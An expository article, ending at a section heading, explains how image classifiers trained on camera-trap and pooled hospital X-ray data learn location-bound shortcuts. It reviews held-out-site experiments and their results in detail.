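# Detecting location-bound shortcuts before deployment in fixed-viewpoint vision systems

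## How a location becomes a clue to the answer

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, such as the species of an animal or the presence of pneumonia on an X-ray. Many classifiers get their pictures from fixed viewpoints, like wildlife cameras strapped to trees or the scanners of a few hospitals. Training on labeled examples teaches a classifier to use any features that help predict the label, including features of the place rather than the animal or patient. A classifier can therefore learn to recognize the place and guess the usual answer there. It then scores well on new pictures from the same places but fails elsewhere.

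A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence the task requires. A site is one camera location, hospital, department or scanner whose images share a look, and a location-bound shortcut works only at the sites where the classifier learned it. An internal test will not expose such a shortcut because it uses new images from the training sites, where the shortcut still works. A held-out-site test, which medical researchers call external validation, uses images from sites that contributed nothing to training.

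### Camera traps and pooled hospital images

A camera trap takes a short burst of pictures whenever heat or motion triggers it. Ecologists leave camera traps in place for long periods to record passing animals. Many of the pictures show no animal, because wind and rising warm air also trigger the camera. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) introduced an early dataset for testing classifiers across camera locations, with 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest. One platform, Wildlife Insights, now holds about 200 million images with human-verified labels, according to *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026). Google trained its open-source classifier, SpeciesNet, on more than 65 million images.

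A camera trap stays fixed, so the same trunk, rock and slope appear in the same part of the frame in picture after picture. Ordinary photo collections, by contrast, contain pictures taken by many people in many places, so the irrelevant clutter averages out, as Beery and colleagues point out. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) includes 203,029 images from 323 traps; the median trap supplied 194 images and the busiest 8,494. With that much repetition, one stable background detail can be enough to identify the trap that took a picture.

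Hospital images have no scenery, but a hospital's equipment and routines repeat across its images in much the same way. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols, compression and preprocessing among the differences that give each hospital its own signal. Traces that come from the scanner, settings, processing or labeling rather than the patient are called acquisition artifacts. Some are crude, such as the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of chest X-rays to mark left or right. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that a neural network picked out these tokens, and that the tokens often differed by hospital.

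Large medical image sets are often built by pooling existing datasets. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calls such a pool a dataset collection and distinguishes it from a multi-center cohort, which a research team designs with explicit inclusion criteria. The paper's own collection holds about 565,000 3D images from 1,034 public datasets. Each dataset in a pool may come from a single hospital. For example, MIMIC-CXR's chest X-rays all come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and CheXpert's all come from Stanford Hospital (*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), so in a pool of those two, the dataset name identifies the hospital. Merging tends to lose the record of where images came from. Kirchhoff and colleagues found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs in their collection, so a dataset that looks like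 a held-out site may share images with the training set.

### The two conditions

A classifier can learn a location-bound shortcut only if the site can be identified from the image and label frequencies differ between sites. If every hospital had the same rate of pneumonia, identifying the hospital from an X-ray would not help a classifier predict which patients had it. Different rates would help only if the images contained some sign of where they were taken.

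Camera traps usually meet both conditions. Animals have habits, so a trap beside a water hole photographs a different mix of species from one on a ridge. Beery and colleagues found that each of their 20 locations had its own distribution of species, even though all were in one region. *WILDS* traces the risk to the same combination of repeated backgrounds and animals' habits, and describes a similar pattern in fixed audio recorders and in river sonar for counting fish, where each sensor has its own background signature.

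Pooled hospital images often meet both conditions too. Classifiers can tell which dataset a chest X-ray belongs to from the image alone, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, and MIMIC-CXR overrepresents intensive-care patients, which makes its labels unrepresentative of a general hospital population. Label frequencies can also differ for reasons unrelated to illness, for example when one hospital's labelers record a possible pneumonia as a case and another's do not.

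### Why training picks up the site

Let *y* be the label (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none), *x* the evidence in the image that comes from the subject, and *s* the site. Odds are the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its opposite. Bayes' rule gives the odds of pneumonia once both *x* and *s* are known:

odds(y | x, s) = P(x, s | y=1) P(y=1) / ( P(x, s | y=0) P(y=0) )

Now suppose that subject evidence and site are independent given the label: among patients with pneumonia, the lungs look the same from one hospital to the next, and likewise among patients without it. Then P(x, s | y) splits into P(x | y) times P(s | y). The site factors combine with the overall rate of pneumonia to give the odds at that site, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

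log-odds(y | x, s) = log( P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0) ) + log-odds(y | s)

The first term on the right is the evidence from the subject. The second is the site's prior log-odds, which measures how common the label is there before anyone looks at the lungs. A classifier that ignored the site would have to use one average for the whole pool instead. Standard training penalizes a classifier for probabilities that stray from the labels, so a network that can detect *s* lowers its penalty by adding the site term. The expected reduction equals the information that the site carries about the label beyond what *x* provides, so it is positive unless the site adds nothing. A location-bound shortcut can therefore appear even when training works as intended, because using the site makes predictions on the pooled data more accurate.

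Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, reach the same conclusion from the theory of calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. They argue that ordinary training calibrates a classifier to the training-set prevalence in each group it can recognize, and that a shortcut is a group-specific prior learned this way.

The independence assumption is a simplification, because a subject's appearance can vary with the site. Sicker patients at one hospital may have more obvious pneumonia, and an infrared night camera changes how an animal looks. In such cases the sum no longer separates into a site term and a subject term, but the site still helps the classifier wherever it adds information that the subject evidence lacks.

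### Pneumonia at two hospitals

Zech and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and their counts show how large the site term can be.

| Hospital | With pneumonia | Without | Rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 | 34.2% | 0.521 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 | 1.2% | 0.0122 |

The odds of pneumonia are about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH. Suppose an X-ray shows a shadow that is ten times as likely with pneumonia as without it. The odds of pneumonia are then 5.2 at Mount Sinai, a probability of 84%, and 0.12 at NIH, a probability of 11%.

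Part of this gap reflects a real difference in illness, since most of the Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labeling probably also contributes, because the software that labeled the Mount Sinai reports counted a film as positive when the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the NIH labels. A classifier that learns to use the site as a clue picks up both the difference in illness and the difference in labeling.

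How good would a classifier look if it used the hospital and nothing else? The usual measure in diagnostic studies is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Give every Mount Sinai film a high score and every NIH film a low one. Of the 15,868 films with pneumonia, 91.5% come from Mount Sinai. Of the 138,648 films without it, 20.1% do. For a two-level score of this kind the formula is short:

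AUC = (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 ≈ 0.857

Zech and colleagues ran the same exercise on their test set and got 0.861. The small difference is expected, since the test sample's proportions do not exactly match those of the full data. The score comes from comparing pairs of one positive and one negative film. In 73% of pairs, the positive film is from Mount Sinai and the negative one is from NIH, so ranking by hospital alone puts them in the right order. In another 25%, both films come from the same hospital and tie. The ranking is wrong in the remaining 2%. A classifier could therefore reach an AUC of 0.86 on the pooled data without using any information from the lungs.

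Wildlife studies have many labels instead of two, so they rely on other measures. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the classifier's highest-scoring label is wrong. Every image counts equally, so common species affect the result most. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. A species' F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images given that species' label that really show it) and recall (the share of that species' images that the classifier labels correctly). *WILDS* uses macro-F1 as its main camera-trap measure because rare species often matter most to conservation.

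Top-1 error and macro-F1 can diverge sharply. About 35% of the camera-trap images in that benchmark show no animal. A program that always answered "empty" would have a top-1 error of about 65%, but its macro-F1 over all 182 classes would be below 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier that always predicted each camera's most common animal would also look better on top-1 error than on macro-F1, because it would never predict a species that isn't the most common at any camera. Macro-F1 is noisy, however, because a species with a handful of test images counts as much as one with thousands. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives no bootstrap confidence intervals for macro-F1 on this dataset, because resampling the test images drops whole species and biases the estimate.

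### What happens when the classifier moves

A site term that was correct where the model was trained becomes an error at a new site. Pneumonia appeared on only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's network, the third source Zech and colleagues used. A classifier that mistook an Indiana X-ray for a Mount Sinai one would start from odds of pneumonia about 50 times too high.

The AUC reveals this error only if it varies from film to film. If the classifier adds the same wrong amount to the log-odds of every film at the new hospital, the ranking and the AUC do not change, although the probabilities are badly off and any fixed alarm threshold is in the wrong place. If some of the new films resemble one training hospital and some resemble another, the error varies and changes the ranking too. The problem is worse for wildlife classifiers, because an unfamiliar clearing may resemble a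 training site where coyotes never appeared. The learned prior then counts heavily against detecting a coyote there.

An experiment by Kina and Petersen supports the idea that a shortcut adds a prior to the evidence and leaves the evidence intact, though their shortcut was not tied to any hospital. They trained a network to find pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on X-rays chosen so that 75% of positive cases showed a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition, and 75% of negative cases did not. On test images where the drain pointed to the wrong answer, the AUC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. Without changing the network, they then recalibrated its scores separately for images with and without a drain, as if both groups had the same rate of disease. The AUC rose to 0.73 on the misleading images and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on images where the drain pointed to the right answer. That figure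 is presumably closer to what the network could tell from the lungs. The repair only works if someone knows whether each new X-ray shows a drain.

### Shortcuts that travel

The chest drain is a shared shortcut, meaning that it also works at other sites. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a classifier that looks for drains can pass a held-out-site test. But it misses the collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived at the emergency department and has no drain yet, when the diagnosis matters most. Zech and colleagues warned that models built on such features "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility."

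*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) lists other examples, none of which depends on a particular hospital: ink circles and rulers that clinicians add to photographs of suspicious skin lesions, measuring marks on ultrasound images, and motion blur in brain scans of patients whose tremor or dementia keeps them from lying still.

A single object can provide both kinds of shortcut. Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients too sick to move, so any sign of a portable machine predicts illness at many hospitals, while the wording that one department prints on its portable films predicts illness only in that department. Testing a model at a new hospital can show that it relies on the wording but miss that it also relies on other signs of a portable machine.

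### When the site is fair evidence

Using the location is sometimes right. *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona, 2019) gives the example of the European toad and the spiny toad, which look alike but tend to live in different parts of Europe. Its method multiplies the image classifier's probability for each species by a separate estimate of how likely that species is at the given place and time of year. This is the sum derived above, with the site given as map coordinates. A blunter method, which *Geo-Aware Networks for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2019) calls label whitelisting, allows only species that people have already observed in the area. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise gave their classifier a list of expected species for each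 of 546 cameras, reasoning that field workers normally know the local fauna.

Location information that the user supplies differs from a shortcut mostly in who controls it. In Google's *SpeciesNet*, the user can enter a country code, and a separate step after the classifier then rules out species that do not belong in that country. Without the code, the program may report a kangaroo in England. A user who moves the camera to another country can change the code, and can still check the raw scores from before the filter. If the network has instead learned a prior from the look of a hillside, nobody chose that prior, and there is no setting to update it when the camera moves.

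Even an explicit prior does harm if it isn't updated when the model moves to a new site or the site itself changes. Jeon and colleagues found that both backgrounds and species mix shifted markedly over time at fixed cameras. A species list based on past sightings also biases the model against newly arrived species, which may be exactly what a monitoring program hopes to detect.

Multiplying a classifier's output by a location prior counts the same evidence twice if the classifier has already inferred the location from the background. Mac Aodha and colleagues assume that image and location are independent given the species, and they acknowledge that a background can break this assumption. With the pneumonia figures, counting the hospital difference twice would change the odds by a factor of more than 1,800 instead of 43.

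## Wildlife classifiers tested at camera locations they have not seen

Beery and colleagues made the first controlled measurement of how much worse a wildlife classifier performs at a new camera location. All 20 cameras were in the American Southwest, so the animals and plants were similar across locations but the backgrounds differed. They randomly picked nine locations for the held-out-site test and one more for tuning. From the other ten, they used pictures from even-numbered days mostly for training and pictures from odd-numbered days for the internal test.

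Alternating days between the training and test sets kept seasonal differences out of the comparison. When the researchers split the pictures at a single date, changes in vegetation and in the animals present made the test harder. But alternation also makes the internal test easy, because the training set contains pictures taken the day before or after most test pictures. Someone who leaves a camera running for another year should expect more errors than the internal test suggests. Jeon and colleagues study this problem with StreamTrap, a benchmark that follows fixed cameras through successive time intervals.

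The team trained Inception-v3, a standard image network, to name 15 kinds of animal. They ran the experiment on whole images and again on images cropped to boxes that people had drawn around each animal. Neither version included empty pictures.

| Input | Error at training locations | Error at new locations | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 115% |
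| Cropped animals | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 140% |

### Points and percentages

Cropping halves the gap in percentage points but widens it in relative terms. After moving the classifier, a user can expect to correct about 22 more wrong labels per hundred pictures with whole images, and 11 more with crops. But the internal test understates the error by a larger factor with crops, so anyone planning a survey from the internal error would have to multiply it by 2.4 for crops and by 2.2 for whole images.

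Cropping removed 57% of the errors at the training locations and 52% at the new ones. A relative increase grows easily when the starting error is small, so the rise from 115% to 140% in the relative increase at new locations is weak evidence that cropping made the classifier more dependent on location. Moving to new locations multiplied the odds of an error by 3.0 on whole images and 2.7 on crops, so by this measure the effect of moving hardly changed.

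That is a little surprising if scenery was the main problem, because removing a location-bound shortcut should help most at the new locations. However, cropping also enlarges the animal. Inception-v3 took images 299 pixels square, and a distant fox in a full frame may cover only a small part of that area. Enlarging the animal helps at every location and can hide any effect of removing the scenery.

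### What the 2018 experiment rules out

The two test sets had similar overall species frequencies, so the new locations did not simply have more of the difficult animals. This check does not cover the mix of species at each camera, which a location-bound shortcut would exploit. The equipment also varied between locations. Three of the locations illustrated in the paper had different types of camera, two with infrared illumination and one with a white flash. Some of the 22 points may therefore come from differences in the camera rather than the view.

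When the researchers added empty pictures and an "empty" label, the error rates stayed almost the same, at 20.83% for the training locations and 41.08% for the new ones, so having to find the animal was not the cause either.

More images from the same training locations improved accuracy at new locations only a little. With a quarter of the images from each training location, the classifier got 80.6% of crops right at new locations. With all of them, it got 83.4% right according to the supplement, or 80.4% in the main experiment. Beery and colleagues also estimated that a species needs about 20 times as many training examples (10,000 instead of 500) to reach the same error at a new location as at a training location. This estimate is rough because it comes from lines that fit the individual species poorly, with an average r² of 0.26.

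Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten made little difference, but the team expected the gap to narrow with many more. iWildCam, the camera-trap part of the *WILDS* benchmark, has 243 training cameras and 48 others for testing at held-out sites. Its standard network's macro-F1 still fell from 0.47 on new pictures from the training cameras to 0.31 at the other cameras. Top-1 accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, which suggests that performance dropped most on the rarer species.

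Detecting animals transferred to new locations much better than classifying them. Beery and colleagues trained a detector to draw boxes around animals and scored it by average precision, which rewards finding animals without raising false alarms. On single frames, the score fell from about 77% at the training locations to 71% at new ones. When the detector could use the most confident frame in each burst, the difference was less than one percentage point. Many later systems therefore use a general detector to find the animal and a separate classifier to name it. The usual detector is MegaDetector, which Microsoft distributes and trained on millions of images from many projects.

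### A new camera or a new habitat

Norman, Bischoff and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, tested classifiers in a forest survey in Malaysian Borneo. Every camera was the same model, which removes an uncertainty in the 2018 experiment. The locations covered five levels of disturbance, from untouched forest to open ground, and the team kept only animal classes that occurred at all five.

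One split of the data kept each burst of ten pictures together, but the same camera could supply both training and test bursts. The other split withheld a tenth of the cameras at each disturbance level. The scores below are mean F1 for networks trained on whole images from a single disturbance level.

| How the team split the data | Test at the same disturbance level | Test at other levels |
|---|---|---|
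| By burst | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| By camera | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Read alone, the first row exaggerates the effect of a change of habitat, because every test picture from another level also came from a new camera. In the second row, a new camera alone lowered the score to 0.32. The change of habitat lowered it by only another 0.05. This comparison is approximate because the two splits used different rules to choose their 14 classes.

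Training on more varied locations helped even when the number of images stayed the same. Norman and colleagues raised the score at unseen disturbance levels from 0.27 to 0.41 by drawing the training images from four disturbance levels instead of one.

Cropping helped more in Borneo than in the Southwest. For networks trained on all five levels, it raised mean F1 at withheld cameras from 0.47 to 0.77. Cropped networks scored 0.87 on the burst split, about 0.10 higher than at withheld cameras. With whole images and four levels in training, networks scored 0.74 on the burst split and 0.44 at withheld cameras, a gap of 0.30. Dense forest may be part of the reason, since it gives a network a lot of scenery to learn and makes animals hard to pick out.

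These figures exclude pictures in which MegaDetector missed the animal, often because only a leg or tail was in view. Counting those as errors lowers the cropped classifier's top-1 accuracy by five points. Including them lowers the whole-image classifier's accuracy by only one point, because it may still identify the animal.

Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *To crop or not to crop*, compared whole and cropped images on a much larger collection and found that cropping improved macro-F1 by around 25%. Cropping also helped on two public datasets. This overall gain supports cropping as a practice but is weak evidence about shortcuts, because enlarging small animals would help even a classifier that ignored the scenery.

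### Removing the rest of the background

A crop still contains some grass and rock around the animal. Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, removed this background from images taken by the same 20 cameras that Beery and colleagues had used. They gave the MegaDetector boxes to Segment Anything, a general program for tracing the outlines of objects, and erased everything outside the outline. They then trained three networks on each kind of input. The table gives top-1 accuracy at the training locations, then at the unseen location, with the difference in percentage points in parentheses.

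| Network | Whole image | Cropped | Cut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 84.4 → 54.4 (30.0) | 89.6 → 75.2 (14.4) | 87.3 → 70.8 (16.5) |
| BEiTV2 | 85.9 → 53.0 (32.9) | 90.1 → 75.0 (15.1) | 89.2 → 75.5 (13.7) |
| EfficientViT-L3 | 83.5 → 60.4 (23.1) | 87.2 → 76.9 (10.3) | 85.5 → 74.2 (11.3) |

Cropping roughly halved the gap in percentage points for all three networks. It also reduced the relative increase in error for each, unlike in the 2018 results, where the gap shrank in points but grew in percent.

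Erasing the rest of the background brought no consistent benefit. Accuracy at the unseen location rose by half a point for one network and fell by 2.7 and 4.4 points for the other two. Segment Anything often failed on infrared pictures and small animals, so some cut-outs probably lost part of the animal. A gap of 11 to 17 points remained with most of the background gone. Something else about the new location must have made the animals harder to identify, unless the cut-outs were worse there.

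The "unseen" results in this experiment come from a single camera, because Vyskočil and Picek scored their networks on the validation images and the 2018 split reserves only one new location for validation. An unusual angle or a difficult local species could explain much of the gap. MegaDetector, which supplies the classifier's crops, may also have been trained on images from these cameras, even if the locations are new to the classifier. Vyskočil and Picek suggest that cropping helped less on their Central European pictures because MegaDetector had probably not been trained on them.

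Their comparison of nine networks on whole images also shows why testing at the training locations is a poor way to choose a model. ResNeXt-50 had the highest accuracy of the nine at those locations, 86.8%, but the lowest at the new location, 35.8%.

### Foundation models at new locations

Recent wildlife classifiers usually start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data so that others can adapt it. Such a model has learned general visual features from far more scenes than any camera-trap project can supply. Vyskočil and Picek tried one, DINOv2, without adapting it. For each new picture, they found the labeled picture with the most similar DINOv2 features and copied its label.

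This method reached 65.9%, 79.9% and 79.6% accuracy on whole images from three small African datasets in which every test location was new. A BEiTV2 network trained on the same labeled pictures reached 53.5%, 83.0% and 41.1%. Training on a few thousand pictures or fewer from a handful of places can evidently do worse than using a good general model without further training, although the 41.1% came from a training run that failed.

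In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) adapted DeepFaune, an open classifier for European animals built on the DINOv2 foundation model, to British wildlife. He retrained part of it on 42,719 crops covering 28 classes. The resulting system, DeepFaune-UK, uses MegaDetector to find each animal and then classifies it. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.991 on held-out crops from his own archive. Fergus had kept bursts and near-duplicates out of the test set, but 16–18% of the held-out images still shared a camera framing with a training image.

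The external test used pictures from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project. DeepFaune-UK labeled 88.8% of them correctly, counting empty frames. A second version, built on the newer DINOv3-based DeepFaune, reached 90.6%.

Extra training pictures from the same archive made little difference. When Fergus gave credit for the right broad group, models trained on a tenth of the crops averaged 88.7% on the external images, and models trained on all of them averaged 87.9%. This fits the 2018 result, where quadrupling the pictures from each location also helped very little.

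A classifier can score well on average and still fail on a rare species. DeepFaune-UK had an F1 of 0.99 for both red and grey squirrels on crops from its own archive. The external set contained only three pictures of red squirrels, all from one burst, and both versions of the model classified all three as grey. Three pictures are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the confusion matters because the model might be used in a feeder that gives contraceptives only to grey squirrels.

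### Test images in the training archive

Fergus collected the MammalWeb test set separately from his training archive, yet some pictures were in both. He compared the files by cryptographic hash, a short code that matches only if two files are identical. Of 21,640 candidate test images, 1,039 were exact copies of images in the archive, and 954 of those matched images in the training portion. The copies came from 25 of the 51 people who contributed pictures.

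Fergus removed every sequence that contained a copy, because removing only the copies would have left other images from the same sequences in the test set. He calculated the scores above on the remaining 20,212 images. A contributor whose pictures had reached the archive might have supplied others from the same cameras, so Fergus also reported results for 1,850 images from the 26 contributors with no known overlap.

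| Model | Main test set | Contributors with no known overlap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK, first version | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune-UK, second version | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| SpeciesNet | 73.4% | 79.1% |

These figures count a label as correct if it gives the right group at DeepFaune's level of detail, such as "squirrel" for either species. The stricter subset gives no sign that familiar cameras inflated DeepFaune-UK's score on the main set. With inflation, DeepFaune-UK should have lost ground to DeepFaune on the subset, but the first version went from 2.6 points behind to slightly ahead. The subset is too small to rule out inflation of a point or two, since resampling by contributor gives a 95% interval of 86.8% to 93.2% for the first version. The newer foundation model's 1.8-point advantage on the main set also disappears on the subset.

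Resizing a photograph or saving it again changes its hash, so the hash check would have missed an altered copy. Matching by contributor helps, but two contributors can photograph the same garden.

Much of SpeciesNet's apparent failure at new sites comes from its use of broad labels. When its confidence in a species is low, it names a broader group, such as "cervidae family" for a deer. It got 59.0% of the main set right when only the exact species counted, and 73.4% when broader groups also received credit. A held-out-site test that counts every broad label as an error can therefore wrongly suggest that a model relies on location.

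### Similar accuracy in desert, savanna and woodland

In November 2026 Fergus published DeepFaune-SSA, a companion system for sub-Saharan Africa that covers 33 animal classes. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested it on pictures from Namibia, Kenya and Malawi, using datasets that were not used to train it. He checked for overlap more thoroughly this time, comparing hashes and also searching for pictures that looked alike. The search found 7,042 candidate pairs, none of which proved to be duplicates on closer comparison.

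| Test set | Habitat | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert Lion, Namibia | Desert | 0.913 | 0.882 |
| Maasai Mara, Kenya | Savanna | 0.894 | 0.922 |
| Nkhotakota, Malawi | Woodland | 0.897 | 0.922 |

Fergus notes that accuracy varied little across the three places and infers that the model does not rely on the backgrounds of any one habitat. The scores are good, but they are weak evidence for this inference because all three places were new to the model. A classifier that had learned its training cameras' backgrounds would be unable to use them in any of the three, and its accuracy could drop by about the same amount in each.

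Comparing scores only across new locations does not reveal a loss that all of them share. In the Borneo results, the whole-image networks scored 0.32 at new cameras in a familiar habitat and 0.27 at new cameras in an unfamiliar one, but they had scored 0.76 at cameras seen in training.

The habitats also differ in their animals. The test sets cover 13 of the model's classes in the desert, 22 in the savanna and 16 in the woodland, and species that are easier to classify could offset a harder background. The ranking of the habitats also depends on the measure, with the desert first on accuracy and last on macro-F1.

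A comparison with familiar cameras would be more informative, but the published figures do not allow one. The classifier alone had a macro-F1 of 0.991 on crops from the archive. On the archive's test images, the full pipeline had an F1 of 0.916, which Fergus calculated by matching predicted boxes to annotated ones. On the external sets, he scored the full pipeline on one label per image, and its macro-F1 was 0.902. The difference between 0.991 and 0.902 therefore combines the effect of new places with the effects of adding a detector and changing the scoring.

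The archive figures also come from cameras the model had not seen in training, because Fergus divided the archive by site. The 0.991 is therefore a held-out-site result within the projects that supplied the training data. It is better evidence that the model did not memorize camera backgrounds than the similarity of the three habitats is, though cameras in the same project may still share equipment and landscape.

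Results from rival models give his inference some support. YOLOv10x, which finds and names animals in a single step, was trained on the same regional data. Its accuracy fell from 0.643 in the desert to 0.542 in the savanna and 0.488 in the woodland, so the three sets were not equally easy for every model. But YOLOv10x mainly failed by missing the animal, which happened in about a quarter of all images. DeepFaune-SSA uses MegaDetector to find animals, so its steady accuracy may come as much from the detector's broad training as from the way its classifier treats backgrounds.

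SpeciesNet's performance also varied, and it scored only 0.342 in the woodland. Across all three sets, it named a species in just 57% of images, but 93.6% of those names were correct.

### Other differences between locations

When a classifier performs worse at a new location, something it relied on has changed. That could be the background, but the species mix, lighting, distance to the animals and camera model often change too, and each of the experiments controls for only some of these.

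| Experiment | Held fixed or nearly so | Still free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Beery and colleagues | Region, season, overall species mix | Camera and flash type, lighting, distance, species mix at each camera |
| Norman and colleagues | Camera model, survey area, list of classes | Species proportions, lighting, distance |
| Vyskočil and Picek | The photographs, with three amounts of background | Everything particular to the one new camera |
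| Fergus, Britain | Country | Cameras, species mix, lighting, distance |
| Fergus, Africa | Maximum number of images per species in each dataset | Cameras, list of species, lighting, distance |

Norman and colleagues used a single camera model throughout and still saw a severe drop in performance, so such a drop can occur without a change in hardware. Different hardware may still add to the loss elsewhere, especially where infrared cameras replace cameras with a white flash.

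The species mix can lower a score even if the classifier ignores the background. The first version of DeepFaune-UK mislabelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species in its vocabulary but absent from the external test set. At a site without fallow deer, that label can only add errors. The choice of pictures can also lower a score. DeepFaune-UK put an animal label on 848 of the 2,857 empty frames, so it would score lower at a site with more false triggers.

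The effects of lighting and distance are harder to separate from the effect of location, because none of the five experiments holds either fixed. Cropping makes a distant animal larger but cannot restore detail the camera never recorded. Many of DeepFaune-SSA's most common confusions, such as spotted hyena with jackal, occurred in infrared pictures taken at night. A network might make such mistakes at any location, and lower accuracy at a new location with more night pictures would then look like a failure to generalize.

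The cut-out experiment comes closest to isolating the background, because it changes the input while keeping the photographs the same. The gap at the new camera was 45% to 58% smaller with cut-outs than with whole images. That reduction includes the benefit of enlarging the animal, so it does not measure the effect of the background alone. A cleaner test would keep the animal at the same size and change only the scene behind it. Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues made composites of this general kind for training in *Copy-paste augmentation improves automatic species identification in camera trap images*. They gained about 8% at new locations, but they took the empty backgrounds from those same locations.

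## Diagnostic models tested at hospitals they have not seen

The wildlife experiments cannot show how much of the performance loss comes from shortcuts, because too much else changes between camera locations. Zech and colleagues got closer to an answer for chest X-rays. They first tested models on X-rays from hospitals left out of training, then ran a second experiment in which they controlled how strongly the hospital predicted the disease.

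The ordinary test used 158,323 X-rays from the three hospital systems. The team trained separate copies of DenseNet-121, a standard image network, to detect pneumonia using X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. They used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. The table gives each network's AUC on each test set.

| Training films | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
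| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks did significantly worse on external tests than on internal ones in three of five comparisons. Each single-hospital network did worse at the other training hospital, and the network trained on both scored 0.931 on the pooled test but only 0.815 at Indiana. The single-hospital networks also scored slightly lower at Indiana, but with only 39 pneumonia films there, chance could explain the difference.

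### Why the pooled score was too high

The network's score of 0.931 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH films is misleading. The same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone, so it did about as well at Indiana, where it scored 0.815, as at the hospitals where it was trained.

In roughly three quarters of the positive-negative pairs in the pooled test, the positive film came from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH. The network must have ranked at least 97% of these pairs correctly to reach an overall AUC of 0.931. When both films came from the same hospital, it ranked only about 79% of pairs correctly.

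Some of that difference is legitimate. The network trained on Mount Sinai alone could not have learned that the two hospitals have different pneumonia rates, yet judging by its scores, it ranked about 90% of the mixed pairs correctly. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and their films probably showed it. Pooling the training data raised the share ranked correctly to at least 97%, but barely changed accuracy within each hospital.

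A developer can run this check without a third hospital by calculating the AUC separately for each training hospital and comparing it with the pooled AUC. The check needs only a record of where each film came from. It will miss a shortcut that works inside a single hospital.

The inflation matters for screening. When the team set the alarm threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set, the pooled network wrongly flagged 29% of films without pneumonia in the pooled test set and 77% in the Indiana test set.

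### Changing only the pneumonia rates

Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts to separate the effect of the shortcut from other differences between hospitals. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and equal rates for men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

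| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal, the network did as well at Indiana as on its internal test. As the rates differed more, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.71 in the 9%-to-1% cohorts and 0.76 in the most extreme ones, so recognizing the hospital could raise a network's internal score considerably.

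This pattern is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy because all five networks were tested on the same Indiana films. If those films were harder to read, they should have been harder for the balanced network too. A difference in equipment cannot explain the pattern either, because every cohort combined films from the same two hospitals in the same proportions.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the confidence intervals are wide (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest score and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network), and the published tests compare each network's internal score with its own Indiana score, not the five Indiana scores with each other. Second, changing the rates also changes which cases the network is trained on. In the first cohort, 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia patients came from Mount Sinai, where the labels were looser,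 and this narrower set of examples could account for part of the decline.

Researchers still train on datasets this lopsided. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) uses a public brain-scan collection in which almost all the images without a tumor come from one source.

### Departments and scanners as sites

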